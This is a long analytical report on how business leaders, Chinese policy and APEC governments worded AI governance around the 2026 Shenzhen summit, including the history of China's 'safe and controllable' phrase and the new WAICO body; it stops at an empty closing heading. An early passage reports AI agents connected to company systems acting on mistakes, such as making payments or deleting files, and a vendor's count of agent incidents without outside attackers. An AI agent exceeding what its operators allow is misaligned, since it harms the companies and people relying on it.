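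Rosario Navarro, who heads the Chilean industry federation SOFOFA, wanted data, knowledge and skilled people to cross borders more easily. Navarro cited the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, which Chile started with New Zealand and Singapore, as proof that very different economies can agree on practical rules. Navarro's examples of such rules covered recognition of electronic invoices, privacy protection and trust in cybersecurity. All three would help a company that sells AI services abroad, but rules for invoices are much easier to agree on than a test of whether an AI system is safe.

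### What people told reporters

Dai Wenyuan, founder of the Chinese business-AI company 4Paradigm, told Yicai in an interview that the most urgent problem for companies was to separate what a model can do from what the company allows it to do. A wrong answer from an older system was only bad information, but an agent connected to a company's main systems can act on the same mistake, for example by making a payment or deleting a file.

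高 set Dai's warning beside figures from Manifold Security, a company that sells security for AI agents. It counted 66 public incidents involving agents between July 2025 and 10 November 2026, and in 57 of them no outside attacker had manipulated the agent. The count includes only incidents that became public, so the true number is probably higher, and the share without an attacker could be quite different among the rest. Nobody can calculate a rate from it without knowing how many agents were in use. Manifold's sales also depend on companies worrying about agents. But if the pattern is even roughly right, companies would have to restrict what their own agents may do as well as keep out hackers.

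Dai said that companies operating in several markets should make their use of data, the running of their models and their agents' permissions "transparent and controllable". This was the closest anyone in the coverage came to the Initiative's phrase "safe and controllable", but Dai was referring to a company's control over its own systems. Dai also advised companies to follow each market's rules, sorting data by sensitivity and running systems locally where the law requires it. Navarro wanted governments to make it easier for data to cross borders, and companies will probably need Dai's advice until that proposal is finished.

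John Quelch, the American executive vice-chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, was the most worried of those who spoke to Yicai. Quelch listed risks to national security and data, a lack of transparency and intellectual property theft, and expected governments to cooperate quickly on regulation to protect themselves. Because Quelch leads a university, this forecast can't count as a request from business.

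China Daily also quoted several executives without saying that they had spoken on stage. Fang Ling, who runs train maker Alstom's Asia-Pacific business, said that rail is safety-critical and that companies must test AI in real operating conditions before using it widely. Poh-Yian Koh of FedEx China said businesses need good data, connected systems and clear governance to expand AI responsibly. Winnie Ma of the clothing company VF Corp asked for responsible governance combined with human judgement. Koh and Ma seem to have been referring to how a company manages its own AI, which it can improve without APEC's help.

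### Which parts of the request have support

The table compares the request with what ABAC and the quoted speakers said about AI or digital business.

| Part of the request | ABAC | On stage | Interviews and press comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | yes | little | Koh, Ma |
| Safe | in 2025 | Miebach, on security | Fang, Quelch |
| Controllable | no | no | Dai |
| Interoperable | yes | Miebach, Navarro | no |
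| Encourages innovation | yes | little | no |
| Benefits everyone | yes | Kande, Yoovidhya | little |

Access and interoperable rules have the most visible support, because ABAC asked for both in writing and executives from different industries and countries argued for them independently. The term "controllable" has the least visible support and most likely came from the chair's staff, though companies might have agreed with it if asked. The stage remarks cited here come from only six of the more than 2,000 people at the summit, and Chinese news outlets chose which of their remarks to print.

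None of the six called for licences for powerful AI models, independent testing before release or liability for damage. ABAC did not propose these in its letters either. Businesses have publicly supported governing AI, but they have shown hardly any support for the kinds of rules that would cost AI developers the most.

This partly supports the objection that companies ask for common rules mainly to save money. In April, ABAC openly asked trade ministers for action to "reduce trade and business costs", including fewer barriers to digital trade. The savings can be large. Chen Chao, an official at China's Commerce Ministry, said that a pilot that lets traders enter their import and export data once and reuse it elsewhere had cut the cost of customs declarations by 66 percent and the time by almost half, according to 高. Companies would hope for similar savings on AI paperwork.

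But the same measure can save money and prevent harm. ABAC's advice on online fraud, for example, cited a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scams cost Southeast Asia 23.6 billion US dollars in 2025. It asked for compatible anti-scam tools and faster sharing of information across borders. A bank would spend less on connecting to different systems, and its customers would be safer because a warning from one country could reach another before the money was gone. Similarly, if ten governments accepted the same thorough test of an AI system, it could cost less and work better than ten superficial tests.

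A weak common rule could cut companies' costs without making AI safer. If every economy had to accept the others' tests, a developer could pass the easiest one and sell everywhere. That would cut costs at least as much as a good common test would. A company that also cared about safety would sometimes have to ask for the stricter test, even though it cost more. Fang came closest to this, though only when discussing trains, by insisting on trials in real conditions before wider use.

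## What "safe and controllable" means in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have used *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") for more than a decade. Foreign companies began to worry about the phrase in 2014, when it appeared in rules on bank computers. Hardly anyone in business is on record asking for the framework in the Shenzhen Initiative to be "controllable".

### The dispute over bank computers

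In September 2014 the China Banking Regulatory Commission and three other agencies told banks to move to "secure and controllable" technology. English translations from this period usually use "secure" for the Chinese word that later ones translate as "safe". Banks had to increase the share of such technology every year from 2015 until it reached 75 percent in 2019. More detailed guidelines in December 2014 required suppliers of some software to file its source code with the commission. The New York Times reported in January 2015 that some foreign suppliers would also have to set up research centres in China.

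The regulator had reason to be concerned. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had revealed how much the agency spied through American technology. A bank that can't inspect its software can't tell whether it contains a backdoor.

American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, sent a letter of objection to the Communist Party's cybersecurity committee, which Xi Jinping led. They complained that China was using security as a reason to make companies buy Chinese products. The groups had sales to protect, but their objection was justified for at least some of the rules. A demand for a research centre in China mostly burdens foreign suppliers, unlike a check for hidden access points, which treats all suppliers alike.

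The regulator suspended the guidelines in April 2015 to revise them. That September, Xi and Barack Obama agreed that cybersecurity rules for commercial buyers should not impose unnecessary conditions based on a supplier's nationality. The foreign companies had stopped one set of rules, but the idea behind it remained official policy. China's National Security Law of July 2015 had already set the goal of making core network technology, critical infrastructure and important information systems "secure and controllable". The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 used a milder term, "secure and trustworthy", for the products legislators wanted to promote.

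### How the phrase entered AI policy

China's cabinet, the State Council, called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its 2017 development plan. Two years later, an expert committee under the science ministry published eight principles for responsible AI, one of which was *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable"). It said AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Unlike the bank rules, this explanation does not depend on where a system comes from.

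The same committee's 2021 ethical norms are more concrete. Under the heading "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", they give people the right to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with an AI system and shut it down at any time.

Xi presented these ideas internationally in October 2023, when he launched the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing. China called on developers to keep AI under human control and on governments to work together to make it more "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". It also opposed the use of technological monopolies and sanctions to cut other countries off from the AI supply chain, most likely a reference to American limits on chip exports. In July 2025, China released an action plan on global AI governance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan's principles included "safe and controllable" and respect for national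 sovereignty.

China also has a more technical document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national cybersecurity standards committee issued it in 2024 and added preventing loss of control to its principles in a 2025 revision. The third version came out on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The committee wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies. Like the earlier versions, it classifies AI risks and sets out technical and managerial responses. The framework is guidance, separate from China's binding rules on AI.

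Xinhua gave the guiding principle of the third version as "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability". Xi had used the same words two months earlier in a speech to the 2026 World AI Conference, according to the Chinese text published by Xinhua. Since the wording appears in both a president's speech and a standards committee's guidance, its use in a document that a Chinese state body drafted for a business summit is unsurprising.

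The official English text, Xi's *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), uses "secure and controllable" for this principle. Later in the speech, Xi uses a longer Chinese phrase that literally means "safe, reliable and controllable", which the official text translates as "safe, secure and controllable". The translators evidently treat "safe" and "secure" as near equivalents, but an English-speaking lawyer might distinguish them because product safety and national security usually fall under different laws and ministries.

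### Who would be in control

Officials have used the phrase for at least three kinds of control, and a system can have one without the others.

**Human control** means that a person can stop or correct the system. The 2021 norms, for example, include a right to shut AI down. In July 2026 Xi called AI "a trusted tool for humanity" that must always stay under human control. This is close to what many AI safety researchers want, although a right to switch a system off is of little use unless someone notices the problem in time.

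**State supervision** means the authorities can see what a system does and intervene. In the same passage Xi asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. A government could use these measures to find a dangerous fault before it spreads or to keep a chatbot from discussing politics, and "controllable" would fit both uses.

**Supply-chain independence** means that a foreign company or government can't cut off the technology or tamper with it. The 2014 bank rules are the clearest example. Other countries want this too. The United States has kept equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of its networks on similar grounds.

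Suppose a hospital in Shenzhen uses an American AI system to read X-rays. The system is under human control if doctors can overrule it and switch it off, and under state supervision if the regulator can inspect the records. But the American supplier could still withdraw the system, perhaps on the US government's orders. A Chinese system would remove that risk, but it could be harder for doctors to correct.

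The wording of the Shenzhen Initiative best supports reading "controllable" as meaning human control. The request to APEC applies "safe and controllable" to the governance framework, and it is unclear what a controllable framework would be. The companies' ethics pledge is more useful because its promises to protect "privacy and security" and to "ensure controllability and trustworthiness" repeat, word for word in Chinese, two of the six headings in the 2021 norms. The drafters may have copied the headings without thinking about the explanations beneath them, but those explanations are still the best guide to what the words mean.

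Any governance framework involves some state supervision, and the text sets no limit on how much a government may demand to see. A member could cite it to support either occasional safety inspections or constant monitoring.

The Initiative gives little support to supply-chain independence. Elsewhere in it, according to Xinhua, businesses ask for an "open, fair, non-discriminatory" environment for trade and investment and promise to help build open and inclusive global supply chains. A rule that favoured domestic AI suppliers would conflict with both. However, the document doesn't rule out the older meaning where it mentions AI, so a government that wanted to exclude foreign models could still call its policy "safe and controllable".

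### How much of the AI passage comes from the host

Xi spoke to the CEO Summit on the morning of 18 November, several hours before the Initiative came out. He mentioned AI only twice. He listed large AI models among the achievements of APEC's members and, in the official English text, called on the region to "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and AI". He did not discuss the risks of AI or how to govern it, and he used neither "safe and controllable" nor "AI Plus". Instead, he pitched China to investors as a "super-sized innovation testing ground" and talked about factory robots, self-driving vehicles and delivery drones.

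The Initiative's AI passage draws far more on Xi's July speech and earlier government documents. The table sets the passage's main phrases beside the closest official wording.

| Wording in the Initiative | Closest Chinese official wording | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A strategic technology leading industrial change | Xi to the Politburo, 2018 | nearly identical |
| Responsible | Expert committee's principles, 2019 | same word |
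| Safe and controllable | Action plan, 2025; Xi, July 2026 | identical |
| Interoperable | "Alignment and coordination" of rules, Xi, July 2026 | different idea |
| Encouraging innovation | Innovation-driven development, Xi, July 2026 | loose |
| For everyone's benefit and for good | Foreign Ministry, November 2026 | same words, reversed |
| "AI Plus" | State Council policy, 2025 | identical |
| Protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness | Expert committee's norms, 2021 | identical |

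On 9 November, nine days before the Initiative came out, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for AI to develop in a way that is *xiangshan puhui*, "for good and for everyone's benefit", Xinhua reported. The Initiative uses the same two terms in reverse order, *puhui xiangshan*. China had already used the idea in the title of an international programme, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.

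The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" policy covers industry, people's well-being and the capacity to govern, among other areas. The AI Plus cooperation that the Initiative calls for has much the same aims. In July Xi mentioned an AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, so China was already promoting the label abroad. An APEC member that agreed to "AI Plus cooperation" would be adopting the name of a Chinese programme, though it could choose its own projects.

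The word "interoperable" does not fit this pattern. In July Xi asked countries to align and coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards to form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". Aligning rules makes them more alike, which interoperability does not require. If China's drafters had written the sentence only from Xi's speech, they would probably have used his word for alignment, *duijie*. ABAC is the likelier source because it had already used "interoperable" for AI rules.

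China, the host, evidently had no objection to interoperable rules. Xi said at the CEO Summit that because APEC's economies differ so much, "taking a uniform approach will not advance cooperation". He was talking about cooperation in general rather than AI, but interoperable rules would fit that view. They would also suit China and most other members, which don't want to change their own laws.

Roughly half of the AI passage uses wording from official Chinese policy. Of the six requests and pledges on AI, the request for AI Plus cooperation and the ethics pledge are mostly in the host's wording. The request to help small firms comes from ABAC's letter. The governance request takes "safe and controllable" and the closing hopes from Chinese policy, and "interoperable" and "encouraging innovation" from business. The other two pledges, on sustainable development and on AI in sectors such as clean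 energy and logistics, are too general to trace.

"Responsible" is weak evidence of influence because nearly every government and company that writes about AI now calls for it to be responsible, so the word could have come from either side. "AI Plus" is much better evidence because hardly anybody outside China would have chosen it.

### The new AI organisation in Shanghai

China has also been building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Under the agreement, WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial,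 safe and fair".

The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Brunei, Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By 9 November China counted 38 founding members.

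At least five of WAICO's signatories belong to APEC: China, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam. The first 29 signatories all came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were not among them. WAICO could not substitute for an APEC framework without these four countries, especially the United States, where several of the companies with the most capable AI models are based.

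In November 2026 WAICO was still mostly a plan. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and Xinhua reported that China was the first member to ratify it. Guo said China would now push to get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South, meaning mainly developing countries. WAICO had no track record yet to show whether it would mostly train people, write standards or hold conferences.

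### Wider access or influence over the rules

China's own explanation is that developing countries need better access to AI and a greater say in how the world governs it. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, says these countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that this governance is fragmented. Xiong (2026), in *Riding the wave of innovation*, described WAICO as "a public good for improving global AI governance".

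The complaint about representation is partly justified. A country without AI companies, large data centres or many specialists has little to bargain with when richer countries write the rules. It may also care more about crop forecasts in a local language than about the risks of the most advanced models. The complaint about fragmentation is a weaker argument for WAICO, since a new organisation without the United States could easily add to it.

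In July Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If China spread the training places evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. That could make a difference to a small ministry with nobody who understands AI, but it would not close a national skills gap. The weather system might help more people, if warnings reach them in time and they have somewhere safe to go.

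Others see WAICO as a bid for influence. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which drew on the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes it as part of "a push to shape global technology governance outside the United Nations system". China proposed the organisation, was the first to ratify its agreement and will host it. Early members can usually shape an organisation's procedures and choose its first projects, and those who join later have to accept much of what is already in place.

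China would dispute the part about the United Nations. Xi called in July for the UN to play an important role, the WAICO agreement upholds the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. But an organisation can respect the Charter and still give its host more influence than a UN body with nearly 200 members would. The aims Xinhua reported for WAICO don't include making binding rules, so any influence would have to come through training, technical standards and habit.

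Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. That position could appeal to developing countries that want to buy advanced chips, and to China, which has been subject to American export controls. American companies that faced China's 2014 bank rules thought Chinese regulators had themselves stretched the concept rather far.

Access and influence are compatible aims, and China very probably wants both. China Daily's *APEC role in AI cooperation draws praise* (2026) quotes Kang Hogu, who directs a South Korean institute on relations with China, describing China in APEC as "a coordinator and a leader" that provides "replicable experience for global AI governance". Kang meant this as praise, but a critic could describe China's role in nearly the same words. Rich countries also tend to spread their own methods through technical help. An official who learns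 to assess AI in Shanghai will probably go home with Chinese checklists, just as one trained in Washington or Brussels would bring back American or European ones.

APEC may get an early test of this in Qianhai, the business district of Shenzhen where China plans a centre for cooperation on cross-border data flows. China Daily describes the centre as an open platform for policy research, regulatory alignment and services to businesses. Zhang Jingjia, who studies APEC at Nankai University, told the newspaper that the main obstacle to moving data around the region is incompatible rules rather than technical barriers, and that complying with all the rules is too expensive for companies. The centre will widen access if it helps, for example, a Vietnamese firm meet Japanese and Australian rules as well as Chinese ones. But if it mainly teaches foreign firms to comply with Chinese law, it will save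 them some money while making Chinese rules the ones they know best.

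## What APEC governments had already agreed on AI

When business leaders asked APEC in November 2026 to build a framework for governing AI, its governments had already agreed on a good deal of wording about the technology. APEC's leaders had adopted a five-year AI programme in autumn 2025. The members' digital ministers met in Chengdu on 23 July 2026, and an APEC forum on AI took place there the next day. Both meetings issued statements on AI. China's Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that China announced its plan for the Qianhai centre at the 24 July forum.

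### The leaders' AI programme of 2025

South Korea hosted APEC in 2025 and led the work on the APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), which the leaders adopted at their meeting in Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November. The South Korean president's office called it the first leaders' agreement on AI to include both the United States and China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*. That description is true only of agreements devoted to AI, since the leaders of the G20, to which both countries belong, welcomed AI principles in Osaka in 2019.

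In the official text from APEC (2025), the leaders aimed to advance AI innovation and "secure, accessible and reliable AI ecosystems", to help every member take part through cooperation and training, and to attract investment in AI infrastructure.

Twelve actions follow. Some involve exchanging policies and forming cross-border partnerships between governments and companies. Others involve teaching civil servants, businesses, workers and consumers to use AI. The rest deal with data centres, power supply and networks, and include using AI to save energy.

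Most of the twelve actions begin with verbs such as "encourage", "promote", "share" and "support". For example, the leaders encouraged members to review their own readiness for AI, but a government could skip the review. None of the actions commits a government to pass or change a law. The leaders acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies" and did not ask members to bring those approaches closer together.

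The leaders also said less about safety than their ministers had. In their August 2025 statement from Incheon, APEC's digital and AI ministers called for a "Safe, Secure and Reliable Digital and AI Ecosystem" and listed "safety, security, accessibility, trustworthiness and reliability" as the keys to spreading the benefits. Three months later, the leaders repeated the last four items in the same order but left out "safety". They also omitted the ministers' call for "robust policy and risk management strategies" and their support for work on fairness.

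Somebody probably removed "safe" on purpose, because the rest of the list is unchanged. Under APEC's consensus rule, one member's objection would have been enough to remove it, but the two texts don't show whether anyone objected. The change is small if "secure" means the same as "safe", but it matters more if "safe" was meant to cover accidents, such as medical software recommending the wrong dose.

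The word "responsible" appears once in the leaders' text, in a passage about consumers. The leaders wanted to raise public awareness of the "responsible use of AI" so that people would have more confidence in AI products. This makes responsibility something for users to learn and places no requirements on developers. The words "controllable", "interoperable", "governance", "regulation" and "risk" do not appear.

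APEC's committees and working groups carry out the programme by adding it to their own plans "where appropriate". They share what they have done with the Digital Economy Steering Group and the Telecommunications and Information Working Group. These two groups are to review progress together every year and hold a final review in 2030. The steering group also reports to the senior officials. Because the programme has no targets, the reviewers can list what members have done but have no basis for judging whether any member has fallen behind.

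### What the digital ministers added in July 2026

On 23 July 2026 the ministers for telecommunications and digital policy adopted the Chengdu Statement, which APEC (2026) describes as "the consensus outcomes of the ministers". The full text (APEC, 2026) has 18 paragraphs on connectivity, economic growth, skills, trust and investment. The ministers repeated the leaders' line about members' different approaches to AI policy.

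The ministers encouraged members to speed up "the responsible adoption of digital technologies and AI". They also encouraged small firms to adopt the technology responsibly. Adoption means using AI, so this wording applies more to a hospital or factory that buys a system than to the company that trains it. The ministers mentioned responsible *development* only once, when they asked for more AI literacy among policymakers so that officials could understand and promote it. Ministries that can't judge a developer's claims will struggle to regulate that developer, so this request may matter more for governance than some of the more ambitious ones.

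The other passages on skills call for wider access to education, vocational training and technical assistance. The ministers also encouraged members to share AI knowledge and technology, but voluntarily and "on mutually acceptable terms". Companies therefore don't have to hand over their technology, and poorer members can't count on receiving any.

Unlike the leaders, the ministers identified some risks, namely data breaches, online scams and "the deliberate misuse of AI". They expressed "deep concern" about scams. All of these could happen even when AI works as its maker intended. The ministers did not mention systems that fail or act against their users' wishes.

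Their remedy was to promote innovation that addresses the risks and to exchange information, with the goal of "a safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment". APEC was using the word "safe" again, but to describe the whole digital environment. The ministers encouraged industry to promote the "secure, reliable and resilient use" of AI and to "enhance accountability". This is the closest they came to a demand on companies, and they did not say to whom companies should be accountable or for what.

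The ministers promised to continue cooperating on "facilitating the flow of data" and on strengthening trust in digital transactions, in almost the same words they had used in 2025. Data was one of the subjects business cared about most, and ABAC had asked in April for trusted flows across borders. The ministers' sentence does not mention borders or the laws that keep data inside a country.

The ministers' statement mentions interoperability once, near the end, where the ministers praised existing APEC projects on infrastructure, security and other technical subjects. Interoperability was a larger topic at the meeting. APEC's *Ministers Seek Common Ground on AI's Future in the Asia-Pacific* (2026) lists "promoting interoperability and digital trust" among the actions under discussion. It also mentions "approaches to AI governance", but the statement does not use the word "governance".

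China's industry ministry went further at its own press conference in July, after the meeting. *China Hosts 2026 APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, an article from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports that the ministry planned to cooperate with other economies on mutual recognition of standards, risk monitoring and emergency response. It also wanted to improve "the safety, reliability, and controllability of artificial intelligence". The other ministers had not agreed to the word "controllability". China may have proposed this wording for the joint statement and met resistance, or it may never have proposed it.

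### The forum and its weaker authority

The High-Level Forum on AI met in Chengdu the next day. Business leaders, researchers and people from international organisations attended along with ministers and senior officials, according to APEC (2026). The participants issued their own statement, which has less authority than the ministers' statement. Ministerial meetings regularly lead up to the leaders' meeting, whereas the forum was a conference that APEC lists under the Digital Economy Steering Group. That group works under the Committee on Trade and Investment, which reports to the senior officials.

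Still, the forum's statement does more than summarize a conference. It uses "we" for APEC's member economies, and its sentence supporting secure open-source AI appears word for word in the Chengdu Statement. It describes good AI infrastructure as "reliable, accessible, scalable, trusted, secure and resilient", the same six adjectives the ministers had used for communications networks. The same officials probably worked on both texts, or at least on these passages.

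The forum went further than the ministers in some places. In its statement, as published by APEC, it promised work on "cross-border data flows, which are critical to AI development". It also encouraged governments to consider "policies that address risks and promote responsible AI adoption", the closest thing to a call for regulation in any of these texts, but did not specify which policies. It praised "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" more warmly than it recommended any safeguard.

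Almost four months before the Shenzhen summit, the forum's participants called for greater transparency from AI developers and for "interoperable governance approaches" similar to the later business request, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). Neither demand is in the statement that governments agreed to.

The forum's statement looks closer to the Shenzhen Initiative in Chinese than in English. The official Chinese version, which the news site Guangming Online (2026) reproduced from China's internet regulator, translates "secure" as *anquan*, the same word that English translators of the Initiative render as "safe". AI development that "prioritizes security" likewise becomes development that puts *anquan* first. A Chinese official could therefore fairly regard the Initiative's "safe" as existing APEC language, while an English-speaking colleague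 might think it was new. Neither version of the forum's statement includes the word "controllable" (*kekong*).

Pedrosa, the head of the APEC Secretariat, told the state broadcaster CCTV in Chengdu that data can move only if economies trust the data they receive and their systems work together. But he added that APEC had no intention of forcing a standardised system on any member. He was describing digital systems in general rather than rules on AI.

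### How much of the business request was new

The table gives the words in each government text that come closest to four of the terms in the business request.

| Text | Responsible | Safe | Controllable | Interoperable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital ministers, August 2025 | "in a responsible manner" | "Safe, Secure and Reliable" | absent | "interoperability in various sectors" |
| APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) | "responsible use of AI", by the public | absent; "secure, accessible and reliable" | absent | absent |
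| Chengdu Statement, July 2026 | "responsible adoption" | "safe, secure, reliable", of the digital environment | absent | "interoperability", of APEC projects |
| AI forum, July 2026 | "responsible development and adoption" | absent; "prioritizes security" | absent | absent |

Governments already used "responsible" routinely, and they expressed support for innovation in all four texts. They had used "safe" in 2025 and again, more loosely, in 2026. "Controllable" was new. The nearest phrase in the earlier texts is "human-centered", but the leaders applied it to policies on work and education, and the ministers applied it to AI products that suit local needs. Neither use refers to a person's power to stop a machine.

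APEC was already familiar with the term "interoperable" from other fields. In May 2026, its trade ministers encouraged members to "accelerate interoperability" in the digital economy, according to Newswav's *APEC ministers push regional integration*. Applying the term to AI rules was new and a considerable step, because a government would have to rely on decisions made by officials it doesn't employ.

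The business leaders most likely got the word "interoperable" from ABAC, which used it for AI rules. But Xiong Jijun, a Chinese vice-minister, also called for "interoperability and mutual certification of technical standards" in May, according to APEC's *Economies Deepen ICT Cooperation as Artificial Intelligence Adoption Accelerates* (2026). China's industry ministry returned to the subject in July. When the chair's staff wrote "interoperable" into the Initiative, they were probably repeating something that both business and the host government wanted, even if business had rules in mind and the government mainly standards.

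The summit's most important addition was the AI governance framework, which none of the four government texts calls for. The 2025 ministers came closest, with a passing reference to "digital governance mechanisms" that could promote dialogue. However, more than 200 policymakers, engineers and standards experts had already met in Incheon to align AI governance and technical frameworks across the region, according to The Sun Malaysia's *APEC boosts AI standards for safe, inclusive economic transformation*.

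The APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030), which Pedrosa called a framework, is a programme for governments to help one another adopt AI. It does not cover how a developer should test a model, or when one regulator should accept another's findings. The business leaders were asking for little that was new if they wanted only more cooperation of this kind, but if they wanted common expectations about how companies build and sell AI, they were asking for something governments had avoided in all four texts.

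The business summit's other requests added less. APEC leaders had agreed in 2025 to share ways of helping small companies adopt AI, and in July 2026 the ministers encouraged members to provide those companies with "affordable and easy-to-deploy" products. Xinhua's text of the Shenzhen Initiative includes pilots and shared infrastructure, which are more specific ways of helping small companies adopt AI. The label "AI Plus" was new to these APEC texts, but the ministers had already endorsed bringing AI into manufacturing, farming and services.

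### What governments had done by November 2026

The APEC AI Initiative (2026–2030) has no budget, so each project depends on a member willing to pay for it. South Korea had the largest task, which was to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center to run training and share information. The leaders noted in 2025 that South Korea would fund and operate it alone. On 19 November 2026, President Lee Jae Myung told them that the centre was "now being established", according to *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026). The centre was therefore still unfinished late in the first of the programme's five years, though a year is a short time to set up an institution.

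Members had started to propose smaller projects in February. APEC's *Committee on Trade and Investment (CTI) Chair's Report* (2026) records that South Korea briefed the committee on the AI programme, while China, Indonesia and the United States each asked it to approve a project on AI and trade. China wanted to study how AI was changing digital trade rules. Indonesia proposed sharing good practice on AI in trade procedures, including its risks and ways to reduce them. The United States proposed policy dialogues between officials and companies.

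The committee did not immediately approve any of the three because at least one member had comments on each. It gave members until 25 February to respond. All ten proposals before the committee received comments, including one for a workplan on paperless trade, so the comments were not a sign of particular hostility to AI.

The American project went ahead. APEC's project database (2026) lists it as running from March 2026 to September 2027, with Australia, Malaysia, Taiwan and Thailand as co-sponsors. It consists of a yearly dialogue and a collection of case studies on AI successes and difficulties, intended to support "industry-led AI innovation". The database lists its cost as zero dollars, presumably because the United States is paying for it outside APEC's budget.

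China has concentrated on creating centres and collecting examples of technology in use. At a meeting of small-business ministers on 4 September, it announced a centre in Guangzhou to help small companies with AI, in addition to the one in Qianhai, according to China Radio International's Korean service (2026). As host, it also published a collection of cases of digital technology and AI being used around the region, China Daily reported.

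Members that pay for their own projects also choose what those projects teach. The subject is industry-led innovation in the American dialogues and the alignment of rules at the Qianhai centre. More such projects could spread useful skills without bringing members' rules closer together.

The Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC), an APEC observer, planned to present a study of AI adoption during the leaders' week in November, including how laws and regulation affect how quickly companies adopt AI. PECC hoped the study would help members carry out the leaders' programme. APEC's Economic Committee was to produce its own report on AI and structural reform, meaning changes to the laws and institutions that hold an economy back, according to Scoop's *Innovation And Digitalization Top Agenda At Ministers' Joint Session*. APEC's two digital groups were also due to hold their first annual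 review of the programme in 2026, but they don't seem to have published any results.

None of these projects changes a rule on AI. The reports and the Chinese study come closest, since a ministry might use them when drafting a law, but it would still have to persuade its own government. Lu Chuanying, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, was more hopeful about the forum's statement. He told CCTV that it would have great influence, partly because some members had found that it fitted their domestic goals very well. That could equally be a reason to expect little from it, since governments that already agree with the statement have little reason to change their policies.

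## What the leaders adopted and where the United States stood

China had hoped APEC's leaders would adopt a document on AI in 2026. When senior officials met in Dalian in late August, China proposed a standalone outcome on a regional free trade area, as well as outcomes on connectivity, AI and the digital economy, according to APEC's *Senior Officials Push for Practical Outcomes as Economic Pressures Mount* (2026). The leaders adopted a statement on technology in November, but it deals with jobs and skills and mentions AI only in the name of the programme they had adopted a year earlier.

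### From 13 to 20 November

China was still asking for results on AI when the leaders' week began on Friday 13 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing wanted members to back a leaders' declaration and "more practical results" on trade, connectivity, the digital economy and AI. EconoTimes reported this in *China Seeks APEC Leaders' Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) and pointed out that the consensus rule gave Washington a stake in the text.

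On Monday 16 November, APEC published an account of the senior officials' discussions that referred to China's proposed statement on AI. According to EconoTimes' *China's APEC AI Proposal Puts Safety and Digital Access on Summit Agenda* (2026), the draft encouraged the use of AI in health care, education and energy. It also called for safe and trusted development of AI and for action on digital divides, or gaps in who can use the technology. The same day, the United States tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using data centres in other countries to access advanced American AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026).

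Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials, told reporters on Tuesday 17 November that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI after discussing its safe deployment and responsible application. Chen gave no details of what they had agreed (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*). Sing Tao Daily, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Chen also said AI should benefit all of humanity and not belong only to particular countries or groups. It also reported that negotiations on the outcome documents were under way, so the consensus was at most an agreement about an unfinished text.

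Chen said members had discussed for the first time how data drives the growth of AI. But in July, participants in APEC's AI forum had already called cross-border data flows "critical to AI development". The subject was therefore not new to APEC, though it may have been new to the senior officials.

The Shenzhen Initiative came out on the evening of Wednesday 18 November. The leaders adopted their own declaration the next day, according to *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), which Xinhua published at 21:50, about 25 hours after it had reported the business request. They also adopted the technology statement on 19 November, but Xinhua didn't publish the text, *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026), until the following afternoon.

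Mao had asked for a declaration. The main document is titled an "Outlook" in English, but APEC (2026) files it as the 2026 Leaders' Declaration, so the difference has no practical effect. Xinhua reported that the leaders adopted the document unanimously.

### AI in the Shenzhen Outlook

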